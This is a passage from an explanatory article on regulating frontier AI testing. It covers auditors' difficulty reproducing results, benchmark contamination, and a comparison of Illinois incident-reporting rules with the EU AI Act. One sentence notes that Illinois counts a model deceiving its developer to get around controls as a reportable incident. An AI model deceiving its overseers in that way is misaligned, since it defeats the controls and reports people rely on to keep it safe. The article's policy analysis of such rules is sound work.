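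Auditors may also struggle to repeat a company's tests. Reuel and colleagues checked whether reports by developers and outsiders on the same models and benchmarks gave the basic settings needed to reproduce a result. Outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields for these settings and developers none. Publishing everything would create a different problem. McGregor and colleagues point out that a benchmark anyone can download helps researchers improve models, but developers can also train on it, which makes it less useful for decisions. An auditor could avoid this by keeping some test questions secret.

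The Illinois law also creates a record of outcomes. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, and within 24 hours if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2029 the state will publish anonymised totals each year, but these won't provide a failure rate unless developers also disclose how much people use their models.

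The definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A breach like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, with no reported deaths or injuries, might therefore not qualify. Near misses are more common than disasters, so leaving them out would discard most of the evidence that could help predict disasters.

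The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a lower computing threshold, presuming that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk". Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The table compares the two laws' rules for such models with the checks used for risk instruments.

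| Check | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test measure the right outcome? | The law defines catastrophe (such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), but developers choose the tests | Developers must assess systemic risks, a broad category |
| Are the accuracy figures informative? | Developers must summarise their results and can't make materially misleading claims, but needn't give error rates | Developers must use up-to-date testing methods, but needn't publish error rates |
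| Has anyone independent tested it? | Yearly audit of compliance; developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in testing | No yearly audit, but regulators can evaluate a model themselves or appoint experts |
| Does it beat a simpler method? | No requirement | No requirement |
| Does it affect decisions? | Developers must follow their own frameworks or risk a fine | Developers must reduce the risks they identify |

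Illinois does the most to enforce the last check, because a company that ignores its own framework breaks the law there. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity from the audit may deter companies more than the fine.

Neither law requires a developer to predict how often a model will misbehave and then publish how often it did. Such a requirement would be fairly easy to add for common failures, since OpenAI has already done this for 20 behaviours. If developers also published the previous model's rates, readers could check whether the tests predicted the new model's rates better than assuming no change from the previous model.
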